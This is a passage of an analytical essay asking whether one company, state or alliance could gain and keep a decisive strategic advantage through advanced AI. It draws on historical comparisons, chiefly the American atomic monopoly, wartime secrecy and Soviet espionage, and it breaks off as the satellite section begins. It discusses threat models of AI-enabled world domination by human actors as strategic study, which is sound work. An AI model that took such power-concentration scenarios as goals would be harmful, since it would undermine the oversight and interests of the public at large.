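# Can One Actor Keep Control of Advanced AI? Evidence from the Nuclear, Satellite, Aviation and Internet Programmes

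## What it would mean for one actor to control AI

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether one company, state or alliance could develop advanced AI before everyone else and then keep it from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom posed the best-known version of this question in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether the leading project would get so far ahead of its rivals that it could dictate the future. He called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the project's advantage in technology and other resources would be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He also asked how large the winning project would be, measured by the number of people whose wishes would steer it, not by its budget or payroll.

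By this definition, a country could have the best AI in the world by a wide margin and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, counts the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures against far weaker opponents, and concludes that being much more powerful than a rival is not enough to impose one's will on it. Katja Grace (2014) describes a second possibility in *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. All the copies of an AI system might together outperform the rest of humanity, but no one would rule because different people and organisations would each control their own copies. She regards this divided control as the usual outcome for a new technology.

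Later writers have applied the idea to states rather than projects. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He was writing about rivalry between the democracies and China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, modelled on the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

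### Why writers turn to earlier technologies

Bostrom thought a lead in AI would probably be decisive if it lasted longer than the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. To estimate how far the leader was likely to be ahead of its nearest rival, he used a table of twentieth-century weapons and space races, and concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical.

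In a guest section of Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a different lesson from history, that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the tool is extraordinarily good. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, making its work equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar effort. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. In his view, anyone who expects AI to put one small group in charge has to explain why AI is unusual among technologies.

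One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world, only overpower the part that could stop it, such as the armies of the largest countries. This limited point seems right, since "the rest of the world" has never acted as one competitor. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. The Industrial Revolution is a middle case. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* observes that it concentrated power in a few leading nations, but that there were always several of them and they held one another in check.

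The atomic bomb has drawn the most attention. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) treats it as a reference case for three reasons: the people involved knew from the start how much it would matter, historians have studied it closely, and all five of the major powers he considers attempted it during the Second World War, so their efforts can be compared. Ord cautions that AI is not in itself a weapon, that companies may do much of the work that national programmes did then, and that even a rerun of the same race might end differently. We cannot tell from one case what was typical and what was luck, which is a reason to study civilian and commercial technologies as well.

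### Four questions that people run together

The claim that one actor "controlled" a technology can mean several things, and four questions pull them apart.

1. Did one group make the breakthrough?
2. Was the work secret?
3. How long did the lead last?
4. Could the leader stop others from following?

A lead is the time between the first actor reaching a capability and the second reaching the same one. A monopoly is the period in which only one actor has the capability. For a single invention, the two are the same period. But when the technology keeps improving, an actor can stay in the lead long after its monopoly on a particular capability ends. Suppose that for ten years one developer reaches every new level of performance six months before its nearest rival. It is in the lead for the whole decade, but its monopoly on any given level never lasts more than six months. The value of that position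 depends on what the developer can do in six months.

An invented case shows how the four answers can differ. A chemical company announces that it is looking for a catalyst that would halve the cost of making fertiliser. Five years later its laboratory finds one, with the help of papers from a dozen universities. The company sells the fertiliser but tells no one the recipe for the catalyst. A foreign rival sees the cheap fertiliser, concludes that such a catalyst must exist, and finds its own recipe three years later. One group made the breakthrough, although it relied on other people's science. The company made the project public but kept the recipe secret. The lead lasted three years, and the company had no way to extend it.

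If the catalyst needed a metal that came from a single mine, and the company's government owned that mine, the rival's chemists would still work out the recipe in the third year, but they could not make the catalyst. The company's lead in knowledge would still be three years, but its monopoly on production would have no obvious end. That monopoly would last only as long as the government chose to keep the metal from foreigners.

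An actor can hold a lead without secrecy. Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may be the only one using it for a while, even after publishing it without a patent. Two secret programmes may also finish in the same month, so secrecy does not guarantee a lead.

### What a programme can hide

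A programme can keep secret that it exists, that its goal is feasible, how it reaches the goal, and which materials or machines it needs. The history of the atomic bomb includes examples of each.

A project's existence is hard to hide when well-known people work on it. Ord recounts that the Soviets realised the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from scientific journals. He doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this.

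Feasibility knowledge means knowing that a thing can be built, without knowing how. Ord describes it as a single bit of information, yet one of the most important secrets of the Second World War. Before anyone has succeeded, a government may spend a fortune on a huge programme and get nothing. Once someone succeeds, every other government knows that the money can buy a result, and no state can keep this secret after using a new weapon in public. The Soviet Union scaled up its programme immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima.

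When most people speak of stealing a secret, they mean stealing a method. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The report described how to separate uranium and build reactors but did not mention implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium inward with explosives to set it off. Some of a method is never written down. A thief with the documents may still lack this tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing.

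An actor can withhold materials and machines as well as hide them, so a rival may know exactly what it needs and still be unable to get it. By the end of the Second World War, for example, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord thinks such control could not have lasted, because low-grade ore is too abundant.

For AI, Bostrom gives a more detailed list of what a developer may disclose or withhold: source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and the organisation's goals. A developer can be more or less open about each. It might, for instance, publish its algorithms in full and say nothing about its data. Bostrom expected that if all developers had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. In that case, a leader that disclosed its methods could still hold an advantage in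 computing power.

### Control by a company, a state or an alliance

The bomb also shows that the size of a project doesn't determine the size of the group in charge. The Manhattan Project employed just over 125,000 people at its peak, by Ord's figures. Almost none of them had any say in what became of the bomb. In Bostrom's account, the military controlled the scientists and engineers, the government directed the military, and the government ultimately answered to the American electorate.

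When a company controls a technology, its managers and owners decide what to build and whom to sell it to, within the law of the country where they work. When a state controls it, officials make those decisions, either in a government laboratory or by giving orders to a private one. An alliance has to settle which members see the results and who may use them. The United States worked on the bomb with Britain and Canada and concealed it from the Soviet Union, although all four were fighting Germany. A single project is one organisation or alliance that does all the leading work under one chain of command, whoever heads it.

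Ownership and control of AI have begun to separate. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes total nationalisation, which the United States has not pursued, from a "soft" form, which the article describes as already under way. One of its examples is a 2023 executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose requirements on developers of powerful models. The dispute became open in February 2026, when the Department of War threatened to use the same act to make the AI company Anthropic change its terms of service. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, notes that it is still unclear how the act could have applied. The government could punish the company that had the model, but neither could simply dictate to the other. Whether an American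 company's lead is also the American government's lead therefore depends on what the government could make the company do.

Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy through AI would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. If he is right, a company could lose its monopoly while it still had its technical lead.

A company may also give up control of its AI by selling it. Grace imagines a developer that supplies modified versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own goals. Much of society would then be directing an AI that only one company had built.

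### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability of its time. To make one, a developer needs compute (processing power), data, methods and skilled staff. The staff first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. Next, in pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions to mathematical problems that a computer can check. Developing a leading system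 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The connection strengths are called the model's weights, and training leaves the developer with a very large file of them. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so customers can see what the model does but cannot download it. A developer can also use a model only inside the company, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about such models. An AI programme can therefore hide even the fact that its best models exist, at least for a time.

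The law has begun to define these terms. The California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 calculations. This fixed threshold will move away from the everyday meaning of the term as the best models improve, and the statute requires a state agency to reconsider the definition every year from 2027.

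### What to ask of each case

The atomic bomb, the first satellites, the aeroplane and the jet engine, and the internet differ in almost every respect, including who paid for them and whether they were weapons. The same questions apply to all of them, and to frontier AI:

- Who first reached the capability, and how much did they owe to published work? Did anyone else reach it independently?
- Which of the four things did they hide, and from whom?
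- How long was it before a second actor could do the same?
- What did the leader do to stop others, and what ended the lead: rediscovery, spying, the movement of staff, or the leader's own decision to share?
- Who gave the orders: a company, a state or an alliance?

The length of a lead depends on which achievement is used to measure it. The same two rivals can be separated by different lengths of time at the first laboratory test, the working prototype and the machine in regular service. A fair comparison uses the same achievement for both rivals, and it is safest to choose that achievement before looking up the dates.

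## The atomic bomb: a secret project and a four-year monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. It ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded a close copy. The lead of four years and six weeks is easy to measure because the two bombs were so similar. It is harder to say how much secrecy contributed to that lead, and whether the United States could have made it last.

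### From fission to the idea of a bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron (a particle found in atomic nuclei) can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. He published almost immediately. The energy from one nucleus is tiny, but if each split releases enough neutrons to split more than one further nucleus, the number of splits grows exponentially. This is a chain reaction, and a large enough piece of the right material (a critical mass) can sustain one.

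The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that would produce one. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. Ord knows of nobody else who had it in the six years before the news of fission spread in January 1939. Then Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi to keep quiet about it, but according to his *Reminiscences*, he was ill with a cold for a week or ten days, and by then Fermi had thought of it too.

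A government could obtain the material for a bomb in two ways. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. A government could separate out the uranium-235, but the two are chemically identical, so the work needs enormous factories. Or it could put natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, a different element that chemists can extract. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.

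Countries working on the bomb often made the same discoveries independently, but none could count on doing so for every step. American physicists worked out the theory of the plutonium route in May 1940, German physicists in July 1940 and British physicists in early 1941. It was less obvious that a uranium bomb works only with fast neutrons, because with slow ones the material blows itself apart too soon. The Americans overlooked this for two years, until the British told them, and the Germans seem never to have considered it.

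### Five wartime programmes

Five of the warring powers set up bomb programmes. The table below follows Ord, except for the German total, which the historian David Holloway gave in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

| Country | Size of the wartime effort | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 125,000 workers at the peak in 1944 | A slow committee until 1942 |
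| Britain | A government committee from 1940; a decision to build in 1941 | No industry to spare for making bomb material |
| Germany | About 1,000 people in all | Lost scientists, mistaken designs, short supplies and low priority after 1942 |
| Soviet Union | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | The German invasion and a lack of uranium |
| Japan | About 100 researchers | A lack of uranium and limited political support |

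The American atomic programme was small until 1942. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn him about atomic bombs, but the programme spent only $15 million in the next three years. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI have in mind the effort that began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the government gave the work top priority. Over the following three years the United States spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three.

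Ord estimates that the project cost about $1.83 billion, or some $30 billion in 2016 prices. This equalled only nine days of American war spending, though at its peak the project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, most of which separated uranium, received 60 per cent of the money. The plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state received 20 per cent, and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 per cent. Turnover was so high that around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

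This money sped up the project by letting Groves's managers pursue both uranium and plutonium, and several ways of separating uranium, at the same time. The two very different bombs were ready within three days of each other. A poorer programme had to guess which route would work, and a wrong guess could delay it by years.

Germany had begun earlier, with a secret meeting in April 1939 and a War Office project immediately afterwards. But half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had cited before 1933 had emigrated. Those who remained did most of their reactor experiments with layers of uranium and moderator. In July 1939, Szilard had found a better arrangement, a lattice of uranium lumps inside the moderator. The Germans first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came close to a self-sustaining reaction, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

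Ord believes that German industry could have supported a bomb, because Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. That comparison shows that the regime could find the money, but not that it could have spared the materials in 1942. That year the army reviewed the uranium work, decided that it would not affect the war soon enough, and passed it to a civilian ministry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he needed. Holloway recounts that Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious.

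Soviet work largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and soon put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. In 1943 Kurchatov had a couple of tonnes of uranium, but a graphite reactor needs about 50. The project remained so small that he later wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who was taking it over, to ask for more support.

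### Was it one group?

Britain did not build a bomb during the war, but it told the Americans that one was practical. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism at the University of Birmingham, calculated how much nearly pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. An associate of Joliot-Curie had published an estimate in tons the year before, but Frisch and Peierls arrived at "something like a pound or two". Their figure was too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, though it would have worked with less. Even so, they had shown that a bomb that had seemed impossible could be built, although producing the uranium would require very expensive factories.

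The British government appointed the MAUD committee of physicists to check the calculation, and in July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He took the findings directly to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both pressed Washington to act. British scientists later joined Los Alamos.

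Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without this help. Groves contradicted himself, calling British assistance "helpful but not vital" but also writing that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Ord's view fits the timing better. The first test came two months after Germany surrendered and a month before Japan did, so if the project had taken even a few months longer, the war could have ended first.

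Émigrés were just as important inside the project. Fermi, who had left Italy because its race laws threatened his wife, led the reactor work. According to Ord, implosion would probably not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. All three had come from eastern Europe.

The Manhattan Project was a single project from late 1942, but it relied on discoveries by several groups. Scientists in Berlin discovered fission, a group in Birmingham made the first practical estimate of the critical mass, and another in Berkeley discovered plutonium. Only the United States had the capacity to try every route to a bomb at full scale in the middle of a war.

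### Szilard's campaign against publishing

Szilard was trying to keep the science secret years before the bomb project began. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. It is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a summary of its case study, concludes that the patent achieved neither aim.

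In 1939 the crucial unknown was how many neutrons each fission releases, because a chain reaction needs more than one. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Only two groups were then doing the decisive experiment, Fermi and Szilard's at Columbia University in New York and Joliot-Curie's in Paris. When Szilard first proposed secrecy to Fermi, Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that a bomb might be possible and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about other matters without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published the news that fission releases neutrons.

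The Columbia physicists had just sent similar papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. Szilard and Teller wanted to delay publication. Fermi did not, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to record the date of each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. The authors would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists backed the plan, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, went along with it although he doubted it would work.

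The French refused, partly because Joliot-Curie believed in open science and his team expected to need public recognition to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would obey a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and they thought copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany anyway. Another reason was a mistaken belief, based on an American press release, that the Washington group had already announced the key result. On 22 April they published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, compared with the true figure of about 2.5.

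Weart traces official research in both Britain and Germany to this paper. The physicist George Thomson warned the British government, and German scientists sent two separate letters to ministries in Berlin. MIRI also holds that the publication led several powers to start work on weapons. Silence would likely have delayed Germany by only some months, because fission was already public and German physicists knew why neutrons mattered. Britain might have lost the same months.

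Szilard had more success in 1940, when the war had changed people's minds. He withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that outlined the plutonium route. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. The government took no part in this, and the United States was still at peace.

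### The withheld graphite result

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could serve as a moderator. Szilard asked them not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, took Szilard's side, and they withheld the number, which has since become famous.

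In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured the graphite that Germany could buy and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. German scientists turned to heavy water, whose only large source was a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement of carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord thinks withholding it probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water.

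Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the usual account of Bothe's error. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure means a better moderator. A German calculation had put the limit for a working reactor at 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite, then subtracted what he took to be the effect of impurities and got 7.5, give or take 1, for carbon itself. That was too high, since Fermi's figure for carbon was 3.0 and the modern one is about 3.2. But Bothe was largely right about the graphite. Using modern data, Park and colleagues put the absorption of his graphite at 7.7, against 4.1 for the graphite that the Americans eventually used. The German graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

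Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The best graphite comes from petroleum coke, and Germany's imports of American coke had ended in January 1940. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but succeeded after finding an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and requisitioning the country's largest graphite maker. On 2 December 1942, Fermi used the purer graphite to produce the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago.

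All this weakens the claim that secrecy misled Germany, because publishing Fermi's figure would not have given Germany the coke. The claim could still be partly right. Hanle wrote in 1942 that testing purer carbon would be worthwhile only if anyone was still considering it for a reactor, and Fermi's figure might have kept that interest alive. But the Germans might not have noticed the figure. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and no one in Germany seems to have used it.

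### What silence and publicity gave away

The censorship itself gave the Soviets a clue. According to Ord, they noticed in 1940 that American physicists had vanished from the journals. In the best-known case, described in Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the physicist Georgy Flerov, then a Red Army lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in 1942 and found no articles on nuclear topics. He wrote to Stalin that Western scientists must be working on a bomb, and urged him to restart Soviet research. Flerov was unusually well placed to notice because he had co-discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being struck by a neutron. His letter was not the only prompt for Stalin's order of September 1942, which Holloway connects with intelligence about German work.

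Groves commissioned the Smyth Report because he expected thousands of scientists to leave the project and talk. The report would set a clear limit on what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed more. Soviet scientists already knew much of what it contained, but it helped them judge which of their spies' reports to believe. They also compared its two editions sentence by sentence. The first mentioned that some fission products can poison a reactor by absorbing the neutrons that sustain the reaction. The Americans removed that sentence from the second edition, which drew Soviet attention to the problem.

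Stalin learned little from Hiroshima that his spies had not already reported. The MAUD committee's finding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Beria suspected that the British had planted the document. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. A ruler who learns from a secret report that a weapon is feasible may not spend a fortune on it if he suspects a trick, whereas nobody could mistake the bombing of Hiroshima for one.

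### What the spies passed on

Soviet intelligence obtained some 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate that Ord cites. A few people supplied most of what mattered:

- John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in 1941.
- Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British programme, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) credits him with key information on implosion and a sketch of the bomb with its important dimensions.
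- Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, described the implosion bomb and ways to purify plutonium.
- David Greenglass, a machinist there, gave details of the shaped explosives that squeeze the plutonium and of the device at the centre that starts the reaction.
- Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over documents and samples of uranium.

Historians are still identifying Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that they have identified Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Security at Los Alamos was strict, but the project needed people with scarce skills, and some of them sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

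Fuchs kept passing information to the Soviet Union after the war. In September 1945 he reported how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and the next month Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

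Historians often estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Carnegie reports Holloway's estimate as months or even years. We cannot test these estimates directly, but we can look at the steps the spies might have shortened.

Intelligence helped Soviet physicists choose a route to the bomb. They had studied only even mixtures of uranium and moderator, and had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium. In March 1943 they learned from intelligence that it did not, and also learned about plutonium. Otherwise they would have learned both from the Smyth Report in August 1945, 29 months later. Richard Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, bases his estimate that intelligence saved two years mainly on this gap. But Kurchatov had only about 50 people at the start of that period, so getting the information 29 months early must have saved him less time than that.

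The design of the bomb is a stronger case. Plutonium from a reactor fissions spontaneously, so a simple bomb that fires one piece into another would fizzle. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, which the Smyth Report left out. Fuchs told Soviet scientists about the problem years before they had the plutonium to measure it themselves. Los Alamos, with the best specialists in the world, needed about a year after discovering the problem to make implosion work. A Soviet team that had to begin work on implosion in 1947 or 1948 could easily have lost as much time.

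Spies could do little to speed up the slowest step, making the plutonium. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, refine it and build reactors. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. Problems closed the first production reactor for about a year, and the uranium enrichment plants yielded no bomb material until 1951, despite the stolen papers on enrichment. An estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years therefore seems reasonable. Without spies, the American monopoly would probably have ended in the early 1950s.

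A government's determination to build the bomb mattered at least as much as its knowledge, as Britain shows. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and took home much of the knowledge that the Soviet Union had to steal. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Its government had decided to build one only in 1947 and gave the project far fewer resources than Stalin gave his.

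### Why the United States could not keep its monopoly

Congress tried to protect the secret with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. The act moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and stopped the government from sharing it with other countries. But the Soviet Union had obtained the design of the plutonium bomb most of a year earlier. The act also shut out Britain, which had helped build the bomb, and this gave the British a reason to develop their own.

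Groves put more faith in buying up the world's uranium ore. American troops had also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany due to become the Soviet zone, and American bombers had destroyed a plant that made uranium metal. This caused the Soviets serious trouble, and Holloway says that in August 1945 they did not know where their uranium would come from. A Soviet team had found about 100 tons of oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov said saved them a year on their first reactor. Uranium had seemed scarce mainly because hardly anyone had looked for it. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, and they eventually had some 200,000 people mining in eastern Europe.

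American leaders expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. Groves knew more about the project than anyone, but he gave three different forecasts within three months in 1945, one of them ten years, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Time's *World War III Preview* reports that he told a Senate committee the Russians would need 20 to 60 years. It also quotes the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had just visited the Soviet Union and thought three years possible. In March 1946, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe, physicists who had worked on the bomb, wrote that a determined country could repeat the work in about five years. Time's *Striking Twelve* later singled out their guess for its accuracy.

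Groves forecast that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb because, according to War on the Rocks, he believed Soviet factories could not give Soviet scientists the support they needed. He knew how hard the work had been, but he underestimated what a dictatorship could do in a ruined country by putting the bomb ahead of everything else, and he didn't know about the Soviet spies.

The intelligence agencies' estimates were closer, but still too late. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces an official judgment that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable. The CIA circulated the same dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Moscow did not announce the test, and the United States found out because it had just finished a system for detecting distant nuclear explosions.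 Holloway observes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the test might have remained secret without this system. The Americans could then have gone on believing they had a monopoly.

The monopoly gave the United States less power than the word suggests. The country had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, although shortly after the war officials had expected to produce 10 to 12 plutonium bombs and six uranium bombs a year. Crews needed days to assemble each bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed some 70,000 people at once, but conventional bombing had killed about 100,000 in one night in Tokyo. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war against Germany and still won. A dozen bombs might not have defeated it, and its army could have responded by invading western Europe.

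Stalin did not expect the Americans to attack, and he told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Holloway describes two Soviet priorities, building a bomb as quickly as possible and, in the meantime, preventing the United States from gaining diplomatically from its own. In 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Its four-year monopoly did not give it a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

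The other possibility was to give up the monopoly by agreement. In 1944, Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping this would prevent an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea. After Hiroshima, the American and Soviet governments arranged for the new United Nations to discuss atomic energy, but by Holloway's account they did not talk to each other about the bomb itself until those negotiations opened in June 1946.

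At the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the mines. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors and stopped their own work while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept their know-how whatever happened. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan never took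 effect.

Better terms would probably not have succeeded. Holloway sympathised with Bohr when he began his research, but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He still believes that President Truman should have spoken frankly to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. That might have made relations less hostile afterwards, although Stalin could also have taken it as a threat.

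### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Ord gives these dates for the first five nuclear powers, with the American lead worked out from the calendar years:

| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
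| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

Countries did not develop fusion bombs in the same order as fission bombs. China tested its first fission bomb four years after France, but it tested a fusion bomb a year before France did, only three years after its first fission test.

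The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb depends on the definition. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake", which used fusion but got most of its power from fission. The American device tested in November 1952 used radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate stage of fusion fuel. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb of this kind in November 1955, so the American lead was three years by this measure, which is the fairer one. The 1952 device would not count if the definition required a weapon that an aircraft could carry, because it was the size of a small building.

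Spying helped the Soviet Union much less with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a "superbomb", which aroused Soviet interest, but the design was unworkable and Soviet scientists spent years on it, as the Americans had. Bethe argued in 1952 that anyone who relied on Fuchs's information would repeat the American failure. Teller disagreed, fearing that Fuchs had also revealed the idea of compressing fuel with radiation. Russian archives later showed that Fuchs had, but Holloway reports that it made little difference because neither side understood in the late 1940s what the idea was good for. The Americans worked out the two-stage design in the spring of 1951, and Soviet physicists arrived at it in early 1954.

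## Satellites: a public surprise and a four-month lead

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit on 4 October 1957. The United States followed with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, so the Soviet lead lasted just under four months, compared with four years for the American atomic bomb. The Americans did not need to steal anything to catch up, because both governments had been building large rockets for years and had said in 1955 that they would launch satellites.

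### What a first satellite required

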